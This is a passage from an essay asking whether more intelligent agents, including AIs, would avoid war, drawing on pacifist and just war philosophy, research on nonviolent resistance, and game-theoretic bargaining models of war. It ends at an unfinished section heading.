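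Bazargan (2014), in *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War*, classes this view as "conditional" rather than absolute pacifism, because it would allow a war that killed no noncombatants. A battle between two fleets in mid-ocean might qualify, but in practice the view differs very little from absolute pacifism.

Most of the disagreement is about Holmes's claim that good results cannot justify the killing. If nobody fights, an invader may kill far more children than the bombers would have. Holmes replies that we are not responsible for what other people do, even when our decisions lead them to do it. On this view, the pilot is responsible for the children beside the railway, but a government that refuses to fight is not responsible for the villagers the invader shoots. Many people accept this distinction when the numbers are similar. It is much harder to accept when fighting would kill one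 innocent person and save a million, and Bazargan rejects Holmes's position as untenable.

### Why contingent pacifists reject almost every war

Contingent pacifists accept that saving enough people can justify killing an innocent person, but they set the threshold very high. In McMahan's illustration, someone with a low threshold might let an army kill ten innocent people as a side effect of saving fifteen, while a contingent pacifist might forbid this even if the army would save 500. Almost no modern war would meet such a standard, because modern wars kill large numbers of civilians.

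McMahan thinks contingent pacifism is the most plausible form of pacifism, and he shows how careful reasoning might lead to it. Most people think it is worse to kill civilians on purpose than to kill the same number while bombing a weapons factory. Contingent pacifists, like many other moral philosophers, deny that the intention makes a difference. But anyone who denies this and sets a low threshold for when killing innocent people is justified has to accept that terrorists may kill ten people on purpose to save fifteen. Raising the threshold avoids that conclusion, but it also rules out nearly all ordinary warfare. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett instead concluded that "what the terror bomber does may be morally all right". McMahan thinks intentions matter, so he doesn't have to accept either conclusion.

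These philosophers disagree about how much intentions matter and how much worse it is to kill than to let die. Their disagreement is not due to some of them reasoning less well or knowing less about war. A perfect moral reasoner would know the answers, but we cannot infer them from the fact that it reasons perfectly.

McMahan's main argument against contingent pacifism is a comparison with driving. Every driver runs a small risk of killing a pedestrian, often for something as minor as seeing a film. Soldiers impose much larger risks, but in a just war they do so to save many lives. If the ban on killing innocent people were strong enough to forbid a just war, McMahan argues, it would forbid most driving too.

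Bazargan replies that McMahan assumes the required benefit rises in proportion to the risk. If killing one innocent person for certain is permissible only when it saves 1,000 others, then on McMahan's assumption, imposing a 1 per cent risk of death would have to save ten people. But perhaps the requirement rises with the square of the risk. A 1 per cent risk would then need to save only a tenth of a life on average, and much smaller risks would need almost no justification. A contingent pacifist could therefore accept the small risk that driving to the cinema poses to others and still oppose war.

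This reply works for a single driver, but it doesn't settle which act to assess. One artillery shell may carry a small risk to any particular civilian, while the whole campaign is almost certain to kill some. A government that decides on war chooses the whole campaign, which favours the pacifist. But a government that builds a road network also knows that drivers will kill people on it. Bazargan shares McMahan's doubts about such a high threshold, and thinks the argument ends at best in an impasse unless pacifists can give a positive reason for the threshold.

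Contingent pacifists have a stronger case if most enemy soldiers are innocent as well. Many soldiers are conscripts who face punishment if they refuse to fight, and governments often deceive them about the reasons for a war. McMahan grants that coercion and deception reduce these soldiers' blame but doubts that they remove it. German soldiers invading Poland had good reason to ask whether their war was just, but hardly any refused to fight. Many Americans who thought the Vietnam War was wrong accepted conscription, although they could have left for Canada or Sweden or accepted prison instead. McMahan quotes the novelist and veteran Tim O'Brien, who wrote that "men killed, and died, because they were embarrassed not to".

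McMahan adds that a person can lose the right not to be attacked without being to blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control may be responsible for the danger even though he did nothing wrong. Soldiers who kill in a war they know might be unjust take a far more serious risk. If this is right, a defending army does not have to treat each invading soldier as an innocent victim, and the high threshold rules out fewer wars.

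### Pacifism for those who misjudge wars

Bazargan thinks the best case for contingent pacifism is that people are bad at telling which wars are just. Larry May, a leading defender of the view, also stresses this difficulty in *Contingent Pacifism and the Moral Risks of Participating in War*. Governments have often called unjust wars just, and such mistakes are disastrous. Governments should therefore presume that any war they are considering is wrong, even though this means staying out of some just wars. The presumption should be stronger for a government with a record of error or deceit.

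For example, suppose that fighting a just war does as much good as fighting an unjust one does harm. A government should then stay at peace if it is right three times out of ten when it calls a war just, but should generally trust its judgement and fight if it is right nine times out of ten.

This is probably the most persuasive pacifist argument for human governments, but it does little to support the claim that greater intelligence brings peace, because it relies on poor judgement. An agent that judged wars more accurately would be less likely to start an unjust war by mistake, but it would also have less reason to stay out of just ones. A perfect reasoner that also knew the relevant facts would not need the presumption against war.

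### The conditions of a just war

Just war theorists list conditions that a government must meet before it may fight. It needs a *just cause*, such as repelling an invasion, and profit alone is not enough. War must be the *last resort*, meaning that no less harmful course would achieve the just cause. It must be *proportionate*, meaning that its harm is not excessive compared with the wrong it prevents. The usual list also includes a reasonable hope of success, the right intention and a legitimate authority. Once the fighting starts, soldiers must observe *discrimination*, which traditionally means they may aim at enemy soldiers but not civilians.

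Philosophers have repeated these conditions for centuries, but McMahan complains in *The Prevention of Unjust Wars* that nobody has analysed them rigorously. Theorists usually list a few just causes without explaining what they have in common. Better moral reasoning could therefore widen or narrow the range of wars that count as just.

The modern debate began with Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). As Lazar (2017) explains in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Walzer defended the equality of combatants, the principle that soldiers who follow the rules of war fight permissibly whatever their side's aims. On this view, a German soldier in 1939 who shot only Polish soldiers did nothing wrong by taking part in the invasion, though Hitler was wrong to order it.

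McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, uses one of Walzer's examples against him. A bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. The robber is guilty of murder and cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan argues that an invading soldier who kills a defender for shooting back cannot plead self-defence either. Walzer sees a difference, because nobody has to rob a bank, whereas states use pressure, deception and appeals to duty to make people fight. McMahan answers that these facts may excuse the soldier but do not make the killing right.

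McMahan has the stronger argument, since pressure is normally a reason to forgive an act, not to approve of it. His view also gives moral understanding more power to prevent wars, because it requires a morally perfect soldier to refuse to join an unjust invasion, and leaders cannot invade if enough of their soldiers refuse. On Walzer's view, that soldier could join the invasion and do no wrong.

### Defence against a genocidal invader

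The three positions differ most clearly in an extreme case, in which an army has crossed the border intending to kill 500,000 members of a minority and has begun killing them. The defending government can stop it by force, but this will kill 20,000 of the invading soldiers and, as a side effect of attacks on the invader's bases, 2,000 civilians who had no part in the invasion.

An absolute pacifist would not fight. The government could help people hide or escape, and citizens could block roads and refuse to obey, but nobody could use an army. Holmes's argument leads to the same result because of the 2,000 civilians. The invader alone would be responsible for the 500,000 deaths.

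For a contingent pacifist, the answer depends on who counts as innocent. If only the civilians count, the defence saves 250 people for each innocent person it kills, which passes even the strictest of McMahan's illustrative thresholds, 50 to one. If the invading soldiers are also innocent, the defence kills 22,000 innocent people and saves about 23 for each, which falls short of that threshold. Bazargan's presumption against war would not rule out the defence, because it gives way when a war is obviously just. His example is defence against genocide, and he asks only that people have reliable evidence besides the government's word.

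A just war theorist would support the defence. The cause is as good as any could be, and the defenders cannot reach a settlement with an enemy that aims to kill the minority. They must still choose their targets carefully. If they could protect the minority equally well without attacking the bases, they should leave the bases alone and spare the 2,000 civilians.

The calculation becomes harder if the invader takes revenge for resistance by murdering another 600,000 civilians elsewhere. If the defenders must count those deaths as heavily as their own killings, fighting back looks wrong. Bazargan argues that they should count the deaths, but give them less weight than deaths they inflict themselves. On his view, revenge killings on that scale could still make the defence disproportionate. A morally perfect government might then have to give in to a sufficiently cruel enemy, or look for another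 way to protect people.

Without such a threat, refusing to fight looks like a serious moral failure. A person may choose to die rather than kill, but a government that makes this choice gives up other people's lives. Kant accepted a version of just war theory partly because he thought states have a duty to defend their citizens. The philosopher David Luban goes further and argues that human rights are worth fighting for even when one's own rights are safe. If so, a well-armed neighbour that could stop the massacre with little harm might also do wrong by staying at peace. McMahan says it is sometimes "morally imperative that a just war be fought".

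Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called themselves pacifists, but both supported the war against Nazi Germany.

### Nonviolent resistance

Pacifists object that comparisons like this treat the alternative to war as doing nothing. Strikes, boycotts and mass disobedience can also defeat an opponent, and if they work better than violence, war is rarely a last resort.

Much of the evidence for this comes from the American political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth thought in 2006 that armed resistance made strategic sense and suspected that only violence had achieved major political change. After a workshop that year, the two researchers spent two years collecting cases.

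*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that nonviolent ones were over six times more likely to succeed fully.

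They suggest that nonviolent campaigns attract more participants and that attacks on unarmed people often turn a government's supporters against it. The evidence for one part of this explanation was weak. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders, but nonviolent methods did not make such disobedience significantly more likely.

The success rates may also overstate how well nonviolence works. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that observers mostly report large, mature movements, so the data may leave out protests that a government crushed at the start. They asked experts to look for missing failures but could not be sure the experts found them all. Their main source on armed campaigns had a similar gap, because it included only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths and so left out many small, failed rebellions. Nobody knows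 whether the two gaps cancel out. Violence will also have a worse record if people take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, even if fighting was their best option.

Nonviolent revolutions have also become much less likely to succeed, though they still succeed more often than violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 per cent of violent ones.

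The figures help least with the genocidal invader. The data include resistance to foreign occupation, but the violent campaigns are rebellions by non-state groups. A country with tanks and an air force has a different chance of stopping an invasion than guerrillas have of ending an occupation. Nonviolent resistance also works largely by making a country hard to govern. In 1990–91, unarmed Lithuanians turned back Soviet troops, but Moscow wanted to keep Lithuania, not to kill its people. An invader who wants the population dead does not need its cooperation. Resistance would have to influence the invader's own soldiers, citizens or trading partners, and that might take too long. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

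Stephan and Chenoweth's findings are still a good reason to think that people take up arms too readily. A just war theorist can accept them and conclude that fewer wars are a last resort. The findings also support the prudential argument for peace better than the moral one, because a clever rebel who cared only about winning would often have reason to choose a strike over an ambush. Stephan and Chenoweth note that most participants in nonviolent campaigns have no principled objection to violence.

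### When only one side is moral

McMahan observes that in virtually all wars at least one side has fought unjustly. We would expect this if a just war is usually a response to a serious wrong, because someone must have committed that wrong. Both sides can occasionally have a just cause, as when two governments each shelter raiders who attack the other's villages. Even then, each government could remove the other's reason for fighting by stopping the raiders it shelters.

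If both sides understood morality perfectly, acted on it and knew the facts, there would be very few wars between them. The would-be aggressor would not attack, so the other side would have nothing to resist. This is the strongest conclusion that the moral version of the claim supports, but it requires both sides to be moral. If only one is, the other can still invade, and the moral side may then have a duty to fight.

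Better moral understanding on one side could still prevent some wars. McMahan thinks the vast majority of people who fought in unjust wars believed their cause was just. He proposes an independent court of experts in law and ethics that would judge particular wars, so that soldiers would have a better guide than their own government. The court would have no power to punish anyone, and would work only if soldiers acted on its judgements. That can be hard, as it was for the many Americans who fought in Vietnam against their own convictions.

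A perfect moral reasoner might start a war against a country that had not attacked it. McMahan thinks it can be right to start a war of humanitarian intervention, in which one state invades another to stop the government there from massacring its own people. Human governments misjudge the facts and disguise their motives, so they have good reason to be wary of such wars. An agent without those faults would have less reason to hold back.

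## Why rational opponents can still go to war

In several mathematical models of war, two sides that reason perfectly still fight. Economists and political scientists have used such models to examine the prudential version of the claim, which is that even agents with no moral concerns might keep the peace out of self-interest. War destroys lives and property that the two sides could have shared, so intelligent opponents, however selfish, should apparently reach a settlement instead.

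### Kant's nation of devils

Kant gave an early version of the argument from self-interest. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a working state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him from the others but would secretly like to exempt himself. A good constitution sets these selfish inclinations against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions, even though their morals have not improved. For example, a devil who would like to steal bread pays for it because the other devils have hired a policeman to protect their own property.

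If Kant is right, even intelligent devils could live in peace without moral motivation, but only under a state that enforces its laws. Independent countries have no such authority above them. Kant thought the only reasonable way for countries to leave this lawless condition was to submit to common laws, as individuals do, but that they would refuse. He settled for an alliance of states as a weaker substitute, and warned that hostilities might break out again at any time. As Kleingeld explains in *Kant's theory of peace*, Kant also thought that true peace required each state to have a republican constitution. In a footnote, Kant added that someone who shares no law with his neighbours injures them even if he does nothing, because his lawlessness is a constant threat. His remark about devils therefore leaves open how they would behave with no one to enforce laws.

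### The bargaining range

The American political scientist James Fearon gave the modern version of the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that showing how a country might gain from a war does not explain why it fought. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree on the outcome they expect without going to war. An explanation has to show what stops them from reaching that agreement. If a king invaded because he expected to gain more than he lost, that explains why he preferred war to leaving things as they were, but not why he preferred it to every possible deal.

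Suppose that A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and the war makes A lose 0.1 and B lose 0.15. These losses are measured relative to the territory's value to each side, so the same casualties count for more when the territory matters less. The expected value of war is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 for B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting. B prefers any share above 0.25, which means that A's share must be below 0.75.

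Every division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both sides. These divisions form the *bargaining range*. If they agree on 0.6, for example, each side gets the share it would expect from war without the costs of fighting. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything.

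The model predicts that rational opponents will avoid war, but a deal within the range need not be fair to the weaker one. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, B would expect −0.05 from a war and would give up the whole territory to avoid one.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must be able to divide the prize finely enough, or make up the difference with money or other concessions. And neither side can enjoy gambling so much that it prefers an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon thinks few leaders have been such gamblers, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that even gamblers would do better to hold a lottery, which could give each side the same chance of winning as war would, without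 the deaths.

This strongly supports the argument from waste. When Gawdat imagines two AIs settling a war in a microsecond, he is in effect claiming that they would find a point in the bargaining range. But even if there is a settlement that both sides prefer to war, they may not be able to identify it, or to rely on it once they have signed.

### Private information

Two sides that disagree about their chances of winning may find no deal that both will accept. Suppose A believes it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. With the same costs as before, A will insist on more than 0.7 and B will concede less than 0.55. Leaders may reach such different estimates because they believe their own propaganda, or because war is so complicated that competent analysts on each side read the same facts differently. Fearon does not count either as a fully rational cause of war, because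 he follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that perfectly rational agents with the same information would arrive at the same probabilities.

Perfectly rational opponents can disagree if they have *private information*, which means one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot verify, such as a secret weapon or its population's willingness to put up with a long war. Rational opponents can even go to war when they agree on who would win.

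Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and that its losses from fighting would be 0.1. B's losses would be either 0.05 or 0.35. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war. B would accept a demand of up to 0.65 if its losses would be low, and up to 0.95 if they would be high.

| A's demand | High-cost B | Low-cost B | A's average result |
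|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Accepts, A gets 0.65 | Accepts, A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | Accepts, A gets 0.95 | Fights, A expects 0.5 | 0.725 |

The demand for 0.65 is safe, but the demand for 0.95 is worth more on average, so a rational A makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war. If war comes, both sides will regret it in one sense, since both would have been better off if A had received a share of 0.6. But A's decision was correct given what it knew, and so was B's. A should take the risk if it thinks the chance that B has high costs is above one in three. At even odds, it should play safe if war would cost it more than 0.25 instead of 0.1. Higher costs can therefore prevent this kind of war, but only if they outweigh the hope of a better deal.

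B could try to prevent the war by telling A its true cost of fighting. If A believed that B's cost was low, A would demand only 0.65. But a high-cost B would then also claim to have a low cost, because it would keep 0.35 of the territory instead of 0.05. Since A knows that both types of B would say the same thing, it learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that, in a model of this kind, letting B make a costless announcement generally leaves A's demand and the risk of war unchanged.

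A has more reason to believe B if B does something that would not be worth doing as a bluff. In the example, a B that would suffer more in a war gains 0.3 by passing for one that would suffer less, so a bluffer would have to lose more than 0.3 by taking the action. Governments try to show resolve by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that would embarrass them if they backed down. Mobilisation is informative partly because it raises the risk of war, which a government unwilling to fight would rather avoid. A rational government may therefore create a real danger of war to prove that it is serious.

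Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and German leaders needed to know whether Russia would fight. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not accept military action against Serbia. The minister was telling the truth, but one who intended to back down could have used the same words. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

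German leaders were hiding information too. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly he supported Austria. He pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. So the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

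Secrets about military strength can have a similar effect. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they refused to make serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew much more than Russia did about the quality of its own army. If the Russians had known what Japan knew, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

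Cases like these do not show that secrets cause most wars. If hidden strength were often important, leaders should become less confident of victory when a weaker-looking rival refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, though leaders often change their minds about whether a rival is willing to fight. He suggests that limits on people's ability to handle complicated problems may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. On this point, the evidence partly supports people who expect greater intelligence to prevent wars.

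Powell points out that secrets are also a poor explanation for long wars. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of what the other can do and how much it will endure. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. A lack of information also doesn't fully explain why Britain went to war with Germany in 1939. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and made concessions to try to satisfy him. They became more willing to fight as they learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

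### Promises that neither side can enforce

Opponents who know everything about each other can still fight if they have a *commitment problem*, where a deal would suit both sides but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 in each of two periods. A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first period but would have only a 0.1 chance in the second, perhaps because B's industry is growing quickly. A war in the first period decides who holds the territory in both, and each side loses 0.1 from a war in either period.

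If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and B can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Their combined expected payoff is 1.8, whereas peace would give them 2 to share. If A took 0.7 of the territory in each period, A would have 1.4 and B would have 0.6, so both would be better off than in a war.

B would not keep this agreement in the second period. B could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it would fight rather than accept less. A can therefore count on no more than 0.2 in the second period. Even if B gave up the whole territory in the first period, A would get at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace. War is worth 1.3 to A, so A attacks.

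This is a *preventive war*, which one side starts now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Neither side has made a mistake or misunderstood the other. B loses as well, and would gladly bind itself to a better offer if it could. B might promise this sincerely, but A has to consider what B will want when B is strong. Together, the two sides have wasted 0.2. But war is still A's best available choice, so it is not irrational in the sense of serving A's own goals badly.

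Powell's general condition for such wars is that the rising side's power grows by more than peace would save. In the example, what B could expect from a war rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.3 instead of 0.1, B would expect 0.6 from a later war and could be relied on to leave A 0.4. The best peace would then give A 1.4, so A would not attack. Slow or moderate changes in power are therefore much less dangerous in the model than large and sudden ones.

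According to Fearon, a declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival can threaten to invade, even if it does not fear an invasion itself. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia would have preferred to promise restraint rather than face a preventive attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so fear of Russia's growing power probably made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

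A concession can also create the shift in power that makes war attractive. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Losing the islands alone would have hurt the Finns much less than a war with the Soviet Union. But they feared that Stalin would use his stronger position to demand more, so they refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell notes that the danger is greatest when a small piece of land makes a large difference to the military balance, as a mountain pass might.

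Peace can be expensive, because each side may have to maintain an army to deter the other. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He thought the expense might "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. He did not start one, but his reasoning is a problem for Gawdat's argument from waste. Suppose that deterring a neighbour costs 0.1 a year for 20 years, and that a war costing 1.5 would certainly remove the threat. Deterrence would cost 2 in total, so an agent that cared only about its own resources would prefer the war.

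### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. Two princes cannot both have the same throne, and two religious communities may each insist on sole control of a holy site. Suppose the territory in the first example cannot be divided, so one side must have all of it. A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.25, so whichever side gets nothing from a settlement would rather fight.

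Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because governments can usually offer something else in return. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in theory have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. In such cases, politics usually prevents a compromise, rather than the nature of the prize.

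Powell argues that an indivisible prize is another commitment problem. The two sides could hold a lottery that gave A a 0.6 chance of the territory and B a 0.4 chance. Before the draw, both would prefer this to war, which has an expected value of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still start a war worth 0.5, and B would be in a similar position if it lost. The lottery would work only if something made the loser accept the result.

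### The fear of a first strike

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Repeated dealings often help people to cooperate because someone who cheats can expect to be punished later, but a gunslinger who breaks this agreement kills the only person who would punish him.

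The advantage of striking first narrows the bargaining range. Suppose that A's chance of winning, which was 0.6 in the original example, is 0.75 if A attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will now keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is no more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, although both sides would still prefer a share of 0.6 for A to a war in which they attacked at the same time. If the first strike changed A's chance by only 0.1 either way, divisions between 0.6 and 0.65 would remain stable. Fearon thinks that such advantages rarely cause wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. But a narrower range does leave less room for error when the two sides also have secrets from each other.

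Fear can have the same effect even when neither side would gain from a successful surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that Schelling is about to shoot, or that Schelling expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Each might fire in self-defence because he fears that the other is about to do the same.

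Schelling asked whether this spiral could trap two rational players. In his example, each values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack at −0.5. If neither could make a mistake, both would hold fire. He then assumed that each side might attack by accident or out of irrationality, with a probability that both know. If that probability is 0.2, holding fire is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both choose to hold fire. If it is 0.6, holding fire is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2, so both choose to attack.

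Schelling found that rational fear has a threshold rather than building up gradually. Below a probability of 0.5, the players' worry does not add to the danger, but above it they are certain to attack. Only one player needs to be above the threshold, because the other will then attack in self-defence, and the first will foresee this. A perfectly rational agent can therefore end up in a war because of its opponent's unreliability, or because of a fault in its own weapons that the opponent knows about.

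### When it pays to seem irrational

In a negotiation, the side that reasons better does not always do better. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat also has no effect on someone too unintelligent to understand it. Schelling argues that the ability to see reason can be a weakness, because an opponent who knows you will be reasonable can rely on you to give in.

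A rational negotiator can gain the same advantage by giving up some of its freedom. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Governments use similar tactics when they make public statements that would make any concession humiliating.

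The tactic is dangerous if both sides use it. In the first example, A might commit to accepting no less than 0.7 of the territory, while B commits to conceding no more than 0.55. Both figures are within the bargaining range, and either commitment might have succeeded alone, but together they rule out any settlement. Schelling describes the same problem between two people who bargain by post and each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives.

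Toughness can frighten an opponent or provoke it. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analysed a bargaining game in which both players dislike risk. When the players would lose little from conflict and the first mover has a large advantage, aggression by one player makes the other more inclined to be aggressive. Otherwise, it makes the other more inclined to back down, and a clever player then has a reason to appear reckless. Such tactics can serve the player's goals on average and still sometimes lead to a war that nobody wanted.

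### Leaders who gain from war

The main objection to these models is that real leaders are often biased, overconfident or corrupt. In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman accepts that uncertainty and commitment problems can make bargaining fail, but he adds three causes. Leaders may not have to answer to the people who suffer. They may want something that violence provides, such as glory or revenge. And they may misjudge their own strength or their enemy's intentions. Fearon set most of these causes aside to study the rational case, but he did not think they were less important in practice.

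Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, studied leaders who stand to gain more from a war, relative to what they risk, than their country does. They found that if neither leader has this bias and the two countries can enforce a peace treaty, some payment from one to the other will always prevent war. If the bias is strong enough, no payment will prevent it.

The first example shows why the strength of the bias matters. Suppose A's leader ignores the cost of the war, including the deaths, because other people will bear it. The leader then values war at 0.6 instead of 0.5, which shrinks the bargaining range to between 0.6 and 0.75 but still leaves room for a deal. Now suppose the war would also make the leader a hero and bring personal benefits worth 0.2. The leader would then value war at 0.8, but B would rather fight than let A have more than 0.75, so there is no deal that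 both decision-makers prefer to war.

Leaders may gain politically from war. Powell shows that a faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power. Peace would leave more wealth for the country as a whole, but the faction's rivals cannot be trusted to share it after they take office. Trager's *A Preference for War* (2024) challenges the assumption that leaders always prefer some settlement to fighting. When a foreign leader uses warlike language, a compromise can look like surrender, and a leader who accepts it may lose political support at home.

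A population might even choose a biased leader deliberately. Jackson and Morelli found that when countries can make payments to each other, at least one will choose a biased leader to strengthen its bargaining position. Its voters are using Schelling's tactic of appointing someone who is harder to satisfy than they are, in the hope that the other side will pay to avoid a fight.

The objection supports the claim that intelligence brings peace, but only for wars that result from mistakes. Overconfidence is one such mistake, and a more intelligent leader should be less prone to it. But a leader who starts a war to stay in office may be reasoning very well. More intelligence would help them see which wars would be politically useful, and perhaps avoid the others. Someone who wants revenge for its own sake is not mistaken about how to get it either.

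The models are also poor at predicting particular wars. Rivals nearly always have secrets and can never fully guarantee their promises, yet most of them are at peace most of the time. Fearon accepts that these constant conditions cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The outbreak of a war depends partly on what the two sides could not know about each other, so a historian cannot fully explain it from what they did know.

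Even so, the models refute the claim that a rational agent would never choose war. One possible counterexample is enough, and the preventive war between A and B is one. A was already reasoning perfectly when it compared 1.3 with 1.2, so a more intelligent A would also attack unless it could find a way to make B's promise reliable.

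## Could more intelligent opponents remove the causes of war?

Premise 4 of the claim is that agents that do not want war avoid it. The bargaining models show that they can still fail to avoid it, because rivals keep secrets and cannot rely on each other's promises. More intelligent opponents might remove these main rational causes of war by finding ways to prove what they know and to bind themselves to what they promise.

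This hope is strongest for advanced AIs because an AI, unlike a human mind, is a computer program that others can copy and read. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton describes how two AIs with broadly human abilities or better might make peace. Each could let the other examine copies of it until its intentions were clear. They could then build a new AI whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Neither would need goodwill, and they could share whatever a war would have destroyed.

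Clifton doubts that this would always work even between AIs. It is harder between AIs and humans, because humans have no code to show, and between states that have reasons to hide their AIs from each other.

### Agreeing on who would win

Disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal, but the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two reasoners must have equal estimates under certain conditions, even if they have seen different evidence. Aumann's agreement theorem requires that they start with the same *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, and update it correctly. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

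The theorem works because another good reasoner's estimate is itself evidence. Suppose A and B both think A has an even chance of winning a war. Each then receives a secret, independent report that correctly predicts the winner 80 per cent of the time, and each report predicts that its recipient will win. A now puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.2. If A's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the disputed territory's value and B's would equal 0.15, A will insist on a share of at least 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.35. But if they announce their estimates honestly, each can work out what the other's report predicted. The reports cancel out and both estimates return to 0.5, so any share for A between 0.4 and 0.65 is better for both than war.

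A has a reason to lie, because it would get better terms if B believed A's chance of winning was 0.8, whatever A's report predicted. Greater intelligence does not remove this temptation and may make the lie more convincing. It also does not give two agents the same prior. Two AIs that learned from different data might interpret the same satellite photograph differently without either making a mistake in its calculations.

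Agreeing about the facts also does not solve a commitment problem. In the earlier example of a preventive war, A attacked even though A and B agreed about everything.

### Programs that read each other's code

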